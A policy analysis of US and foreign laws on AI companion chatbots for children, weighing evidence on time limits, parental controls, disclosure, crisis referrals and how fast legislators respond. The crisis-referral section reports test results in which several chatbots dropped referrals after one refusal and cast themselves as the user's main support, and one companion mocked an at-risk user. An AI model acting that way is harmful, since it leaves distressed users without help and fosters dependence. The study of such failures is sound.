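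A 2024 lawsuit by Kentucky revealed how TikTok had tested a prompt that appeared by default after a teenager had used the app for 60 minutes in a day. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or about 1.4%. The complaint alleges that TikTok had planned to reconsider the design if the prompt reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%. The company's measures of success included "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage" but not reducing screen time. According to the complaint, TikTok did not try to improve the tool after the test.

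OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reported the same figures that October, a year before Newsom signed SB 243. The figures are most relevant to that law's three-hour break reminder, which a child can also ignore. The two-hour daily limit in Adam's Law is stronger because only a parent can lift it. Its closest precedents are Asian restrictions on video games.

From November 2019, China limited players under 18 to an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) compared the 11 weeks before the rule with the 11 weeks after it, using about 7 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion player profiles. The share of profiles with heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day on six days a week, rose slightly from 0.77%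 to 0.88%. Many other countries had similar or larger rises over the same period.

In September 2021 China tightened the rule to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Heavy play rose again, from 0.44% to 0.59%. Children may have avoided the limits by borrowing an adult's account, hiding their location or choosing games that didn't enforce the rule. Zendle and colleagues also checked whether players had opened extra accounts, but new installations fell.

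These data cover players of every age, so they are weaker evidence about children than they look. If minors made up a fifth of all heavy players and the rule stopped half of them, heavy play overall would fall by only a tenth, and it often varied by more than that from week to week. The study makes a large effect on gaming as a whole very unlikely, but the rule could have had a moderate effect on children that the combined data don't show.

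South Korea's curfew provides better evidence on this point because researchers could compare age groups. From November 2011, the government banned children under 16 from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used national surveys to compare about 142,000 adolescents aged 15 or under with about 102,000 older ones, whom the curfew did not cover. Relative to the older group, the younger group's daily internet use fell by 3.6 minutes in 2012 and 3.2 minutes in 2013. By 2014 the relative decrease was no longer statistically significant, and in 2015 it had become an increase. The curfew did not change sleep or internet addiction.

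The survey measured all internet use, so some children may have played less and spent that time online in other ways. That would still count against the policy, because its purposes included getting children to sleep. Girls and students with low grades reduced their use more, and for longer, than others, so the policy had some benefit that the average does not show.

In August 2021, South Korean ministries announced that they would abolish the curfew. They said it was having no positive effect and no longer suited the way children played games, as Bahk reported in *Korea to lift game curfew for children*. The Asia Business Daily's *Reflecting on the Abolition of the Mandatory Game Shutdown System* describes the replacement, under which companies block access when families ask. The government took ten years to drop the rule and had other reasons for doing so, but this is one of the clearest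 cases in any country of officials giving up a child safety measure that had not worked. The 2026 settlement between Meta and American states blocks teenagers' access by default during the same hours. The attorneys general are not known to have considered the Korean results.

China's internet regulator also proposed reminders for chatbots in its December 2025 draft rules on humanlike AI, which would require companies to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

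Using AI less could still help people even if limits on use are hard to enforce. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group gave up AI for two weeks and the other for a single day. The longer break reduced loneliness, even though most participants used AI for practical tasks and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. AI assistants may therefore replace some human contact even when people use them only for work.

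This finding partly answers Sarah Kreps's objection that a daily limit makes little sense for a tool that also tutors children. But the participants accepted $40 a week to stop completely, whereas Adam's Law would let a child use each company's chatbots for two hours a day. A trial of that limit among teenagers would be more useful to legislators, and California could arrange one before the limit starts in July 2027.

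### Parental controls

Companies and legislators both like parental controls, since they let families make different choices and restrict nobody else. Their main weakness is that few parents use the ones that social media companies provide. By the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Social Media Today. The Hill reported that parental tools on Snapchat and Discord were used for less than 1% of their underage users, based on figures that companies disclosed to the US Senate. Snapchat's tools already let parents decide whether a child may talk to its chatbot, My AI.

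Parents report more use of controls in surveys than the companies' figures show. In a survey by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit, and the polling company Ipsos, 47% of parents said they made full use of the controls available to them (Fortune, 2025). The survey asked about seven kinds of control, including web filters and spending limits, so a parent who restricts a phone could answer yes without linking accounts on Snapchat. Some parents probably also exaggerate. The companies' figures are therefore a better guide for a chatbot law that depends on linked accounts.

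Parent Zone's British report *Empowered or overwhelmed?* (2026) found that parents needed less time to find and switch on a parental control than in 2023. But companies had added many new controls and defined them inconsistently, so parents could still miss an important setting.

Many parents also don't know whether their child uses a chatbot, so they are unlikely to set up controls. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did, and about three in ten parents were unsure. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, OpenAI's controls allow a parent with a linked account to set quiet hours and turn off voice mode or saved memories, but not to read the teenager's conversations. FOSI tested an earlier version in November 2025 and found delays before restrictions took effect.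 No figures are known for how many families use these controls.

Protective defaults largely avoid the problem of low uptake. If only one parent in a hundred opens the settings, a time limit that is off by default protects one child in a hundred, while one that is on by default protects every child whose age the company knows, unless a parent removes it. Adam's Law and the Meta settlement both set time limits that are on by default. Whether or not their drafters had the uptake figures in mind, this improves on the tools that social media companies offered, though it does not protect children who register as adults.

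### Telling users that a chatbot is not human

Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI is less obviously a borrowed tool, because social media users were mostly talking to people. Utah already required this of mental health chatbots in 2025. Many legislators seem to have assumed that reminding children that a chatbot has no feelings would make them less attached to it.

The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo challenged that assumption in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point to several studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots while knowing they were not human. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not mock them or spread what they say around school. Confiding makes them feel closer to it, and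 a reminder that it is not human could strengthen this effect.

Their more serious concern is about isolated users. Someone who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel lonelier when reminded that it is not a person. The two researchers warn that, in extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They base this on reasoning and individual cases, not on a trial of reminders, and they expect less risk when a conversation is not emotional. They ask for research on when companies should send or pause reminders.

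Other researchers recommend disclosure. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship tended to report lower well-being, especially if they used them intensely or shared a great deal about themselves. It advises companies to make clear that a chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and cannot replace human care. The association cannot show whether chatbots lowered these people's well-being or whether a notice would help.

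Experiments on chatbot design give legislators firmer evidence. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) tested 2,400 participants from several countries and found that they rated a chatbot as more human when researchers gave it more humanlike features and a more sociable manner. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) measured people's attachment over several weeks to chatbots that researchers had adjusted to be more or less relationship-seeking. Relationship-seeking versions made people feel more understood, rely more on the chatbot and disclose more to it. Attachment was greatest when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking, so a rule that stopped only the most extreme behaviour could miss the versions that produce the most attachment.

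Both experiments were available before most of the twelve states acted. They suggest that changing how a chatbot behaves is a more promising way to limit attachment than adding a notice. A disclosure rule alone would let a chatbot tell a child it missed them, as long as a notice followed saying that it cannot miss anyone. Many of the laws also restrict emotional manipulation of minors, and Adam's Law requires companies to stop their chatbots from claiming to have emotions.

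Disclosure still has the simpler purpose of preventing deception. That makes a notice at the start of a conversation and a ban on claiming to be human easy to defend, even if they do nothing about dependence. Repeated reminders need a better justification because they could interrupt a user in distress. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) says it is unclear how effective safeguards must be to comply with California's law. A company may therefore be able to comply by showing a notice that users ignore.

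### Crisis referrals

In 2010, search engines began showing helpline numbers in response to searches about suicide. Legislators who later required chatbots to do something similar could draw on years of experience. People who reach a crisis line generally seem to benefit. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which reported less distress after a call. However, callers have already decided to seek help, so these results do not apply to everyone who sees a number.

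Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, examined searches in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google showed helpline notices in all four places, but Bing showed them only in the United States and Britain, which made a comparison possible. The notices had no detectable effect on whether people searched about suicide again, and they were not associated with harm. People were more likely to look for prevention information later if the ordinary search results contained more pages that discouraged suicide.

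Search records cannot show who called a hotline, so the notices may have helped some people without the study detecting it. Cheng and Yom-Tov recommended keeping the notices and making prevention pages easier to find. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* reached a similar conclusion after many people clicked on an advertisement offering help, even though a hotline banner probably appeared above it.

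*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* tested a chatbot that encouraged people at risk to use crisis services. Nobody reported using these services in the follow-up survey, although three people did in separate daily surveys. The most common reasons people gave for not using them were that they did not think it would help or had managed on their own. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that there was still little research on whether young people use the hotlines that social media platforms show them automatically.

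A 2019 trial on Koko, a peer support app with mostly young users, had a more encouraging result. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, covered 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis. The app gave everyone a list of crisis services. It then asked one group how likely they were to use the list, and only 21.8% said "very likely". It asked the other group what was holding them back and briefly addressed their concern. For example, it told people who feared that a call would bring the police that this happens in less than 1% of cases.

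Among people who answered a follow-up survey some hours later, those in this group were 23% more likely to have used a crisis service. The estimate is uncertain because fewer than half of the participants replied and use was self-reported. One of the three researchers had co-founded Koko. Still, the method costs little to run, and a chatbot could apply it in the same conversation.

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user expressed suicidal thoughts, refused referrals to outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. Every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the chatbot's first reply. But after a single refusal, eight of the chatbots stopped mentioning outside help in at least half of their conversations.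 The average number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Persistence alone is not a good measure of safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but rarely asked whether the user was safe, while the Claude models asked in nearly every reply after a refusal. Nepal and colleagues think it is unclear how long a chatbot should persist. More troublingly, chatbots that stopped urging outside help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less.

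The test was limited because it used a script rather than real conversations with distressed teenagers, and it left out the extra instructions and safety systems that companies add to their apps. Examples from companion products are still worrying. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a chatbot playing a therapist that recognised a simulated user was at risk and then mocked him. These examples don't show how often such failures happen.

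The annual reports that SB 243 requires will count referrals, and nearly all 17 chatbots would look equally good by that measure. Oregon's rule is better designed because it covers what the chatbot does when a user remains suicidal after receiving a referral. Oregon's legislators anticipated this problem, since they wrote the rule before Nepal and colleagues published their results. The rule will still be hard to enforce because clinicians have not agreed on the best response.

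### The evidence on each tool

| Tool | Earlier use | Evidence | Present use in chatbot laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | TikTok's 60-minute prompt | Teenagers' use fell by 1.5 minutes a day | SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors |
| Time limits | Gaming restrictions in China and South Korea | No fall in heavy play among all players in China; only a small, temporary fall in internet use in South Korea | Two hours a day by default under Adam's Law |
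| Parental controls | Instagram, Snapchat, Discord | Fewer than 10% of teenagers covered on Instagram, and under 1% on the other two | Common in laws with extra protection for minors |
| AI disclosure | Mental health chatbots in Utah | People become attached to chatbots they know are not human; researchers disagree about reminders | All 12 states |
| Crisis referrals | Search engines and social media | No sign of harm and little measured benefit from notices alone; answering people's concerns increased use of services | All 12 states |
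| Age checks | Social media age limits | Most Australian children with accounts kept them in the first three months | Colorado and Georgia require age estimates; Adam's Law relies partly on device signals |

### Access to data, which legislators left behind

Researchers obtained much of this evidence by luck. TikTok's test became public through a lawsuit. Zendle and colleagues depended on a games-industry company that chose to share its data, while the Chinese companies required to monitor children's playing time did not give independent researchers their records. Only South Korea had a regular public survey that researchers could use to test its policy.

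*AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) argues that researchers' access to platform data does not last when companies grant it voluntarily. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to large platforms' data, including non-public data, to study risks to society. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, worked on the rules for that access.

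Researchers' access to company data is the most useful tool that American legislators did not carry forward to chatbots. California came close, but the final amendments to Adam's Law removed researchers' access to anonymised audit data. Such access matters more for chatbots than for social media, because outsiders can study public posts without a company's help, while only the user and the company can see a private chatbot conversation. Without access, researchers must ask users to donate their conversations, which is slow and difficult.

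Companies reasonably object that these conversations may contain a child's medical history or deepest secrets. But many important questions can be answered without anyone outside the company reading the conversations. A company could publish the figures on heavy use that the Federal Trade Commission has already requested from several firms, and show how they change after a two-hour limit begins.

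### Failed transplants, missing recalls and lessons that transfer

Ambrose, at ITIF, criticizes the reuse of social media tools for chatbots, including time limits and warning labels as well as bans and age verification. The TikTok and Korean results support her on time limits. But the parental controls she prefers also have a poor record, and no one has yet shown that many more parents would use them if they were more accessible.

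Ambrose also proposes that operating systems let parents mark a device as a child's, so that apps could check for the mark without collecting more personal data. Parents would not have to enter an age in every app, but the proposal has the same weakness as California's device signal. Her criticism applies more to age checks and time limits than to crisis protocols. She wants policymakers to address conversations about suicide, and the evidence suggests that existing referrals do too little.

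Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, thinks legislators have borrowed from the wrong field. She would treat companion chatbots as a public health problem, much as regulators treat drugs and medical devices. Companies would have to show before launch that a product has working safeguards, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. They would also have to report harms afterwards. An agency could order a recall, which a company could often carry out with a remote software update, as carmakers now do for some faults.

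Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary. Bernstein argues that companies cooperate because they know an agency could force them to. She also wants people to regard proposed bans on AI companions for minors as recalls, since a company could return to the market with a safer design. This comparison is only partly convincing, because a recall needs a safety test and the GUARD Act, a federal bill, does not include one. Under the bill, a company could offer minors a chatbot that no longer simulates a relationship, but it could not win approval for a companion by proving it safe.

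Approval before launch is harder, because there is no accepted way to measure whether a chatbot displaces human relationships. Results from the trial of giving up ChatGPT suggest that a strict test might exclude ordinary assistants as well as companions. Companies also change their models far more often than drug makers change a drug. Mandatory reporting is the strongest part of Bernstein's plan. It would give a regulator information that no American state now collects in full. Bernstein points out that companies already gather much of it for their own purposes. Recalls for specific, testable faults, such as encouraging self-harm, would be a sensible next step.

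Wu (2026), in *Governing AI Companionship*, finds more worth keeping in social media regulation. Age restrictions and notice-and-takedown, in which a company removes harmful material after someone reports it, could apply to companions, though enforcement technology limits what they can achieve. Takedown would work for a harmful character in an app's public library, but much less well for a private conversation, which no bystander sees and the child may not want to report. Wu expects lawsuits and antitrust measures to help with addictive design but is uncertain about legislation. Lawsuits have so far produced TikTok's test results and Meta's settlement, which supports Wu's point about them.

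Wu also identifies problems that experience with social media cannot solve, including the social power companies gain when many people depend on their companions. Belli draws three lessons for chatbots: require outside audits, protect privacy before business models become hard to change, and pay attention to how companies make money. He notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, still rely mainly on companies' own tests. In European food law, by contrast, legislators define what "safe" means and public authorities take samples to check. Regulators could do the same for chatbots by running test conversations about self-harm, as Nepal and colleagues did. They could not yet test for emotional dependence this way, because it develops over weeks and has no agreed threshold.

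## Whether responses became faster

Officials who keep reusing weak tools might still have learned to use them sooner. Whether they have depends on which events mark the start and end of the response lag. It can start with a product launch, a death, a press report or a lawsuit, and end with a governor's signature, the date a legal duty takes effect, a first penalty or a first measured result.

How quickly California passed SB 243, its first chatbot law, depends heavily on the starting point. Newsom signed it in October 2025, about three years after Character.AI opened to the public, 19 to 20 months after Sewell Setzer died, 12 months after his mother sued, and six months after Adam Raine died.

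### Lags from first event to first evidence

The table gives lags in whole months. Those that end in 2027 or later assume that the California laws stay on schedule.

| Law | First event | Law signed | Main duties in force | First evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri harassment law | Megan Meier's death, October 2006 | 20 | 22 | None known |
| | First press report, November 2007 | 8 | 9 | None known |
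| UK Online Safety Act | Molly Russell's death, November 2017 | 71 | 92 | About 96 (Ofcom's second survey) |
| California Design Code | Frances Haugen's disclosures, autumn 2021 | About 12 | About 54, and only in part | None known |
| California SB 243 | Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | 19–20 | 22 | 40 (counts of crisis referrals) |
| | Lawsuit, October 2024 | 12 | 14 | 32 |
| Adam's Law | Adam Raine's death, April 2025 | 17 | 27 | 45 (first audits) |
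| | Lawsuit, August 2025 | 12 | 22 | 40 |

The time from a death to a signed law was at most about three months shorter for California's chatbot laws than for Missouri's law 17 years earlier. The time from a death to the start of the main duties was the same for SB 243 as for Missouri's law, and it will be five months longer for Adam's Law.

Counting from the death is unfair to Missouri, though, because the FBI was investigating the hoax and had asked Megan's family to keep quiet, so legislators could not have known about it for the first 13 months. Fox News' *Missouri Gov. Blunt Signs Bill Outlawing Cyberbullying* says the story became public through an article in a local newspaper. The governor signed the bill less than eight months after that article, while each California law took about a year from the lawsuit that made the death behind it widely known.

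Other states also responded quickly to cyberbullying. By ABC News' count, nine passed laws in 2008. Twelve states had passed chatbot laws by September 2026, 22 months after the Setzer lawsuit. The shortest lags were in responses to cyberbullying. Massachusetts enacted an anti-bullying law less than four months after 15-year-old Phoebe Prince took her own life in January 2010, and Nova Scotia took only weeks in 2013.

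Measured from product launch, the response to chatbots looks faster than the response to social media. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed both Adam's Law and AB 1709, which bans addictive features for under-16s. Instagram had launched almost 16 years earlier, in October 2010, and Character.AI four years earlier, in September 2022. California's first major design law for children came about 12 years after Instagram's launch, and its first companion chatbot law came about three years after Character.AI's. Launch is also the only starting point from which the response to chatbots was clearly faster than the response to cyberbullying, since MySpace was almost five years old when Missouri acted.

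Chatbots also spread faster, so a shorter lag can still leave many children exposed. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, reports that Instagram took two and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. Counting from that point, California took more than nine years to pass the Design Code and less than three to pass SB 243. That is still an improvement, but a smaller one than when counting from launch.

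After Haugen disclosed Facebook's research, however, California passed the Design Code in about a year, as quickly as it later passed its chatbot laws. Much of the delay over social media came before the disclosure, when few officials thought product design was their responsibility, and after the law passed, when companies challenged it in court. If companies challenge Adam's Law, its duties may start later than the table shows.

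Attorneys general responded faster to AI companions than to social media. They sued Meta two years after Haugen's disclosures, but Utah sued Snap over its chatbot eight months after the Setzer lawsuit, and Kentucky sued Character.AI 15 months after it. Penalties did not come faster. Missouri prosecutors brought their first charges within months of the harassment law taking effect, while SB 243 had produced no known awards by early December 2026.

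The wait for evidence has shortened most. States began passing school bullying mandates around 2000, but economists did not produce a comprehensive estimate of such laws' effects until the mid-2010s. Ofcom surveyed children four months after Britain's duties began, and Australia's eSafety Commissioner published results seven months after the age limit started. California has not matched them, because its first chatbot data will count crisis referrals and its first audits will check whether companies comply.

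### Why Missouri could act so quickly

Missouri legislators updated an existing harassment offence by removing the requirement that a message be written or sent by telephone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missouri passes cyber-bullying bill*. The Missouri House of Representatives' *SB 818 Modifies various provisions relating to stalking and harassment* (2008) lists other changes, mostly new wording for existing crimes and higher penalties. Police, prosecutors and courts were already in place to enforce the law, so it could take effect two months after the governor signed it.

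Adam's Law needed far more text, about 5,900 words in GovBuddy's reproduction, because legislators had to decide how a company determines a user's age, what it must test before a release, how a chatbot may talk to a child and who may read an audit. Companies then need time to build what the law requires, which is a fair reason for the ten months between signature and the date the main duties take effect, but a weaker one for waiting until 2029 for the first audits.

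The politics also differed. A harassment law punishes future offenders, who have no trade association to oppose it, while California's chatbot bills faced an industry coalition. Even so, Adam's Law passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to Senator Steve Padilla, and Lecher reports that OpenAI supported it. Months of negotiation had made that support possible but also weakened the audits.

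If regulating design is harder than punishing users, matching Missouri's pace is a kind of improvement. Earlier work on social media clearly saved California some time. For instance, a chatbot in a web browser may receive no age signal from the user's device. Eichen and Leong explain that companies must then use the standard from California's 2024 law on addictive feeds. In May 2026, the attorney general proposed detailed rules for that standard, under which a self-declared age would not be enough. Colorado's draft rules for chatbots, published in August, would accept largely the same methods of estimating age.

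Borrowing a standard can also mean taking on its delays. The attorney general's rules were not due until the end of 2026, about two years after the law they implement.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

The table covers five laws in three jurisdictions, and someone who already knew the outcomes chose the first events. A different choice could reverse the result. For example, a defender of California could show that the state got faster by counting from the deaths, and a critic could show that it got slower by counting from the publicity.

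Legislators sometimes begin work before the event that makes a bill famous. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) shows that two senators introduced the bill on January 30, more than two months before Raine died, so the six months from his death to the signature don't measure how fast they worked. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* says that the bill gained more public attention after his death and after the reports about Meta's chatbot rules. Ireland's 2020 law against online harassment is a clearer example. It is known as Coco's Law, after Nicole Fox, who died in 2018, but a member of parliament had introduced the bill in 2017.

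The sponsors of Adam's Law wrote it after Raine's death but built on SB 243 and the vetoed AB 1064, so measuring the response time from his death leaves out some of the drafting.

It is also hard to say which rule counts as the first. According to the digest at the top of SB 243, California already required social media platforms to take steps against the cyberbullying of minors. In Australia, the first major rule for large social networks could be the 2015 cyberbullying scheme or the 2025 age limit, and the choice changes the lag by ten years.

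The table is also biased because it leaves out governments that have not acted. The federal bill named after Megan Meier failed, and neither the Kids Online Safety Act, introduced in 2022, nor the GUARD Act on chatbots is known to have become law. Averaging only the laws that passed makes legislatures look faster than they are. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, so they count the time those patients have survived so far. A proper study of response lags would likewise include every state and count the time so far for those that have not acted.

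Finally, response times depend partly on when legislatures meet. A story that breaks shortly before a session can lead to a law within months, while the same story a few months later may have to wait for the next session. Differences of three or four months are therefore too small to support any conclusion about learning.

### Studies of regulatory lag

Researchers have done little to measure regulatory response times across technologies. *Regulatory lags for New Technology* (2013), a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes regulatory delay, the wait for permission to use a technology that already works, from regulatory lag, the gap between a technology becoming feasible and officials regulating it. Drug companies mostly face delay. Software companies can usually release a product without permission, so the public mostly faces lag with software.

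According to the notes, most research concerned heavily regulated industries such as insurance. A 1979 study found that price changes in car insurance took 11 months in unregulated American states and 21 months in regulated ones. The study measured how much regulation slows a business, but did not measure how soon officials regulate a new one. The notes therefore give their own rough estimates of the time before the first rule: more than five years for high-frequency trading, more than six for self-driving cars and about 30 for computer hacking. Three years for companion chatbots would be quick by comparison, but one writer picked these three cases, and each estimate depends on what counts as the first rule.

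Legal scholars call the wider difficulty the pacing problem. Kaal (2016), in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law’s Diminishing Capacity*, describes it as innovation accelerating while government agencies' procedures slow down. The FTC's social media study, which took 45 months, fits that description. The chatbot laws fit it less well, perhaps because legislatures can move faster than agencies when the public is alarmed.

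Public attention may explain much of the speed. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, another LessWrong post, counted AI regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. They rose from 0.15 a month to one a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The frequency of searches for AI helped predict regulatory action, and the volume of news coverage added nothing once the analysis included searches. The author coded the events by hand, and the count doesn't measure how long regulators took to respond. There was also more AI to regulate after 2022. Still, the result is what one would expect if officials were responding to public interest, which they can do without having learned anything from social media.

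### Products that change during the wait

Chatbot companies changed their products during the 17 months between Raine's death and the signing of Adam's Law, so this lag is not directly comparable with one for a product that stayed the same. OpenAI added parental controls in the autumn of 2025 and teen accounts in August 2026, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s. The teen accounts already barred romantic conversations, which Adam's Law will restrict from July 2027. Legislators were partly writing rules for products that had since changed, although their bills probably encouraged some of the changes.

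New versions of chatbots are not always safer. Nepal and colleagues compared older and newer versions of five chatbots, and in every case the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner. Test results for last year's model are therefore weak evidence about this year's.

Adam's Law deals with this better than a rule with fixed dates could, because a company must assess the risks to children before it releases any update that "materially changes" how a chatbot functions or performs. A company that made such a release every two months would carry out 12 risk assessments in two years, or fewer if it covered several comparable chatbots at once. But it would need only one independent audit in that time, unless one of its own assessments showed an increased risk to children. Independent auditors could therefore review a change many versions after its release.

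### Whether acting early is worth the risk

In *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, Bernstein makes the main case for speed. She argues that governments can influence a new technology's design and business model only for a brief period. Academics had urged companies for years to build privacy into their products, but by the time the public and policymakers listened, collecting data had become normal and companies such as Meta depended on it. Makers of AI companions had not yet settled on a business model, and children were less attached to companions than to social media. She therefore expects an age limit for companions to meet less resistance.

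Survey evidence gives Bernstein some support. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's 2026 survey, far fewer young people said they could not live without ChatGPT than said the same about YouTube. Bernstein accepts that early rules may restrict benefits nobody has discovered yet, but she thinks societies usually make the opposite mistake of regulating too late.

Defenders of waiting reply that a lag can be deliberate and useful. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged, Part 1* describes regulators who wait until a technology matures so that they understand it and do not stifle it. Australia waited in this way on age verification for pornography sites in 2023, but did not wait on the social media age limit a year later.

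*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is more critical of haste. It places technology laws in a long history of moral panics and calls them "panicked, preachy, and prone to overreach." Nova Scotia's hurried law, which a court struck down, is an example. But laws that take longer can also fail in court. California modelled the Design Code on an existing British code, and judges still blocked its most demanding parts.

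The most precise argument for waiting comes from finance. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares regulation to an investment that a company can make now or later. A regulator who waits keeps the option to act once more information arrives. That option has value, and the regulator gives it up by acting now.

An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose there is an even chance that companion chatbots harm children. A restriction does 10 points of good a year if the chatbots are harmful and 6 points of harm a year if they aren't, because children lose something useful. Evidence that settles the question arrives after one year, and officials count only the effects over two years in total.

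| Policy | Total if chatbots are harmful | Total if they are not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now, permanently | 20 | −12 | 4 |
| Wait a year, then restrict only if they are harmful | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait a year, by which time restricting achieves less | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Restrict now, then repeal if they are not harmful | 20 | −6 | 7 |

Waiting scores 5 points and a permanent restriction scores 4. If companies become harder to control during the year, as Bernstein fears, waiting falls to 3 and acting now is better. The best option is a restriction that officials lift if it proves unnecessary. Bernstein allows for this when she says an age limit could be temporary.

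Whether to act now or wait also depends on the rule. Stopping a chatbot from encouraging suicide takes almost nothing away from children, even if chatbots are otherwise harmless. If that loss is set at zero, acting now averages 10 points and waiting averages 5, so there is no good reason to wait. Banning companions for everyone under 18 causes a real loss if the fear is mistaken, so waiting is more valuable.

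The example makes two assumptions that are generous to both sides. The first is that evidence arrives after a year. In practice, companies hold most of the data, and waiting alone will not make them release it. The second is that officials would repeal a restriction that proved unnecessary. South Korea did abolish its gaming curfew, but only after ten years. Adam's Law has no expiry date that would force California's legislators to review the evidence and vote again.
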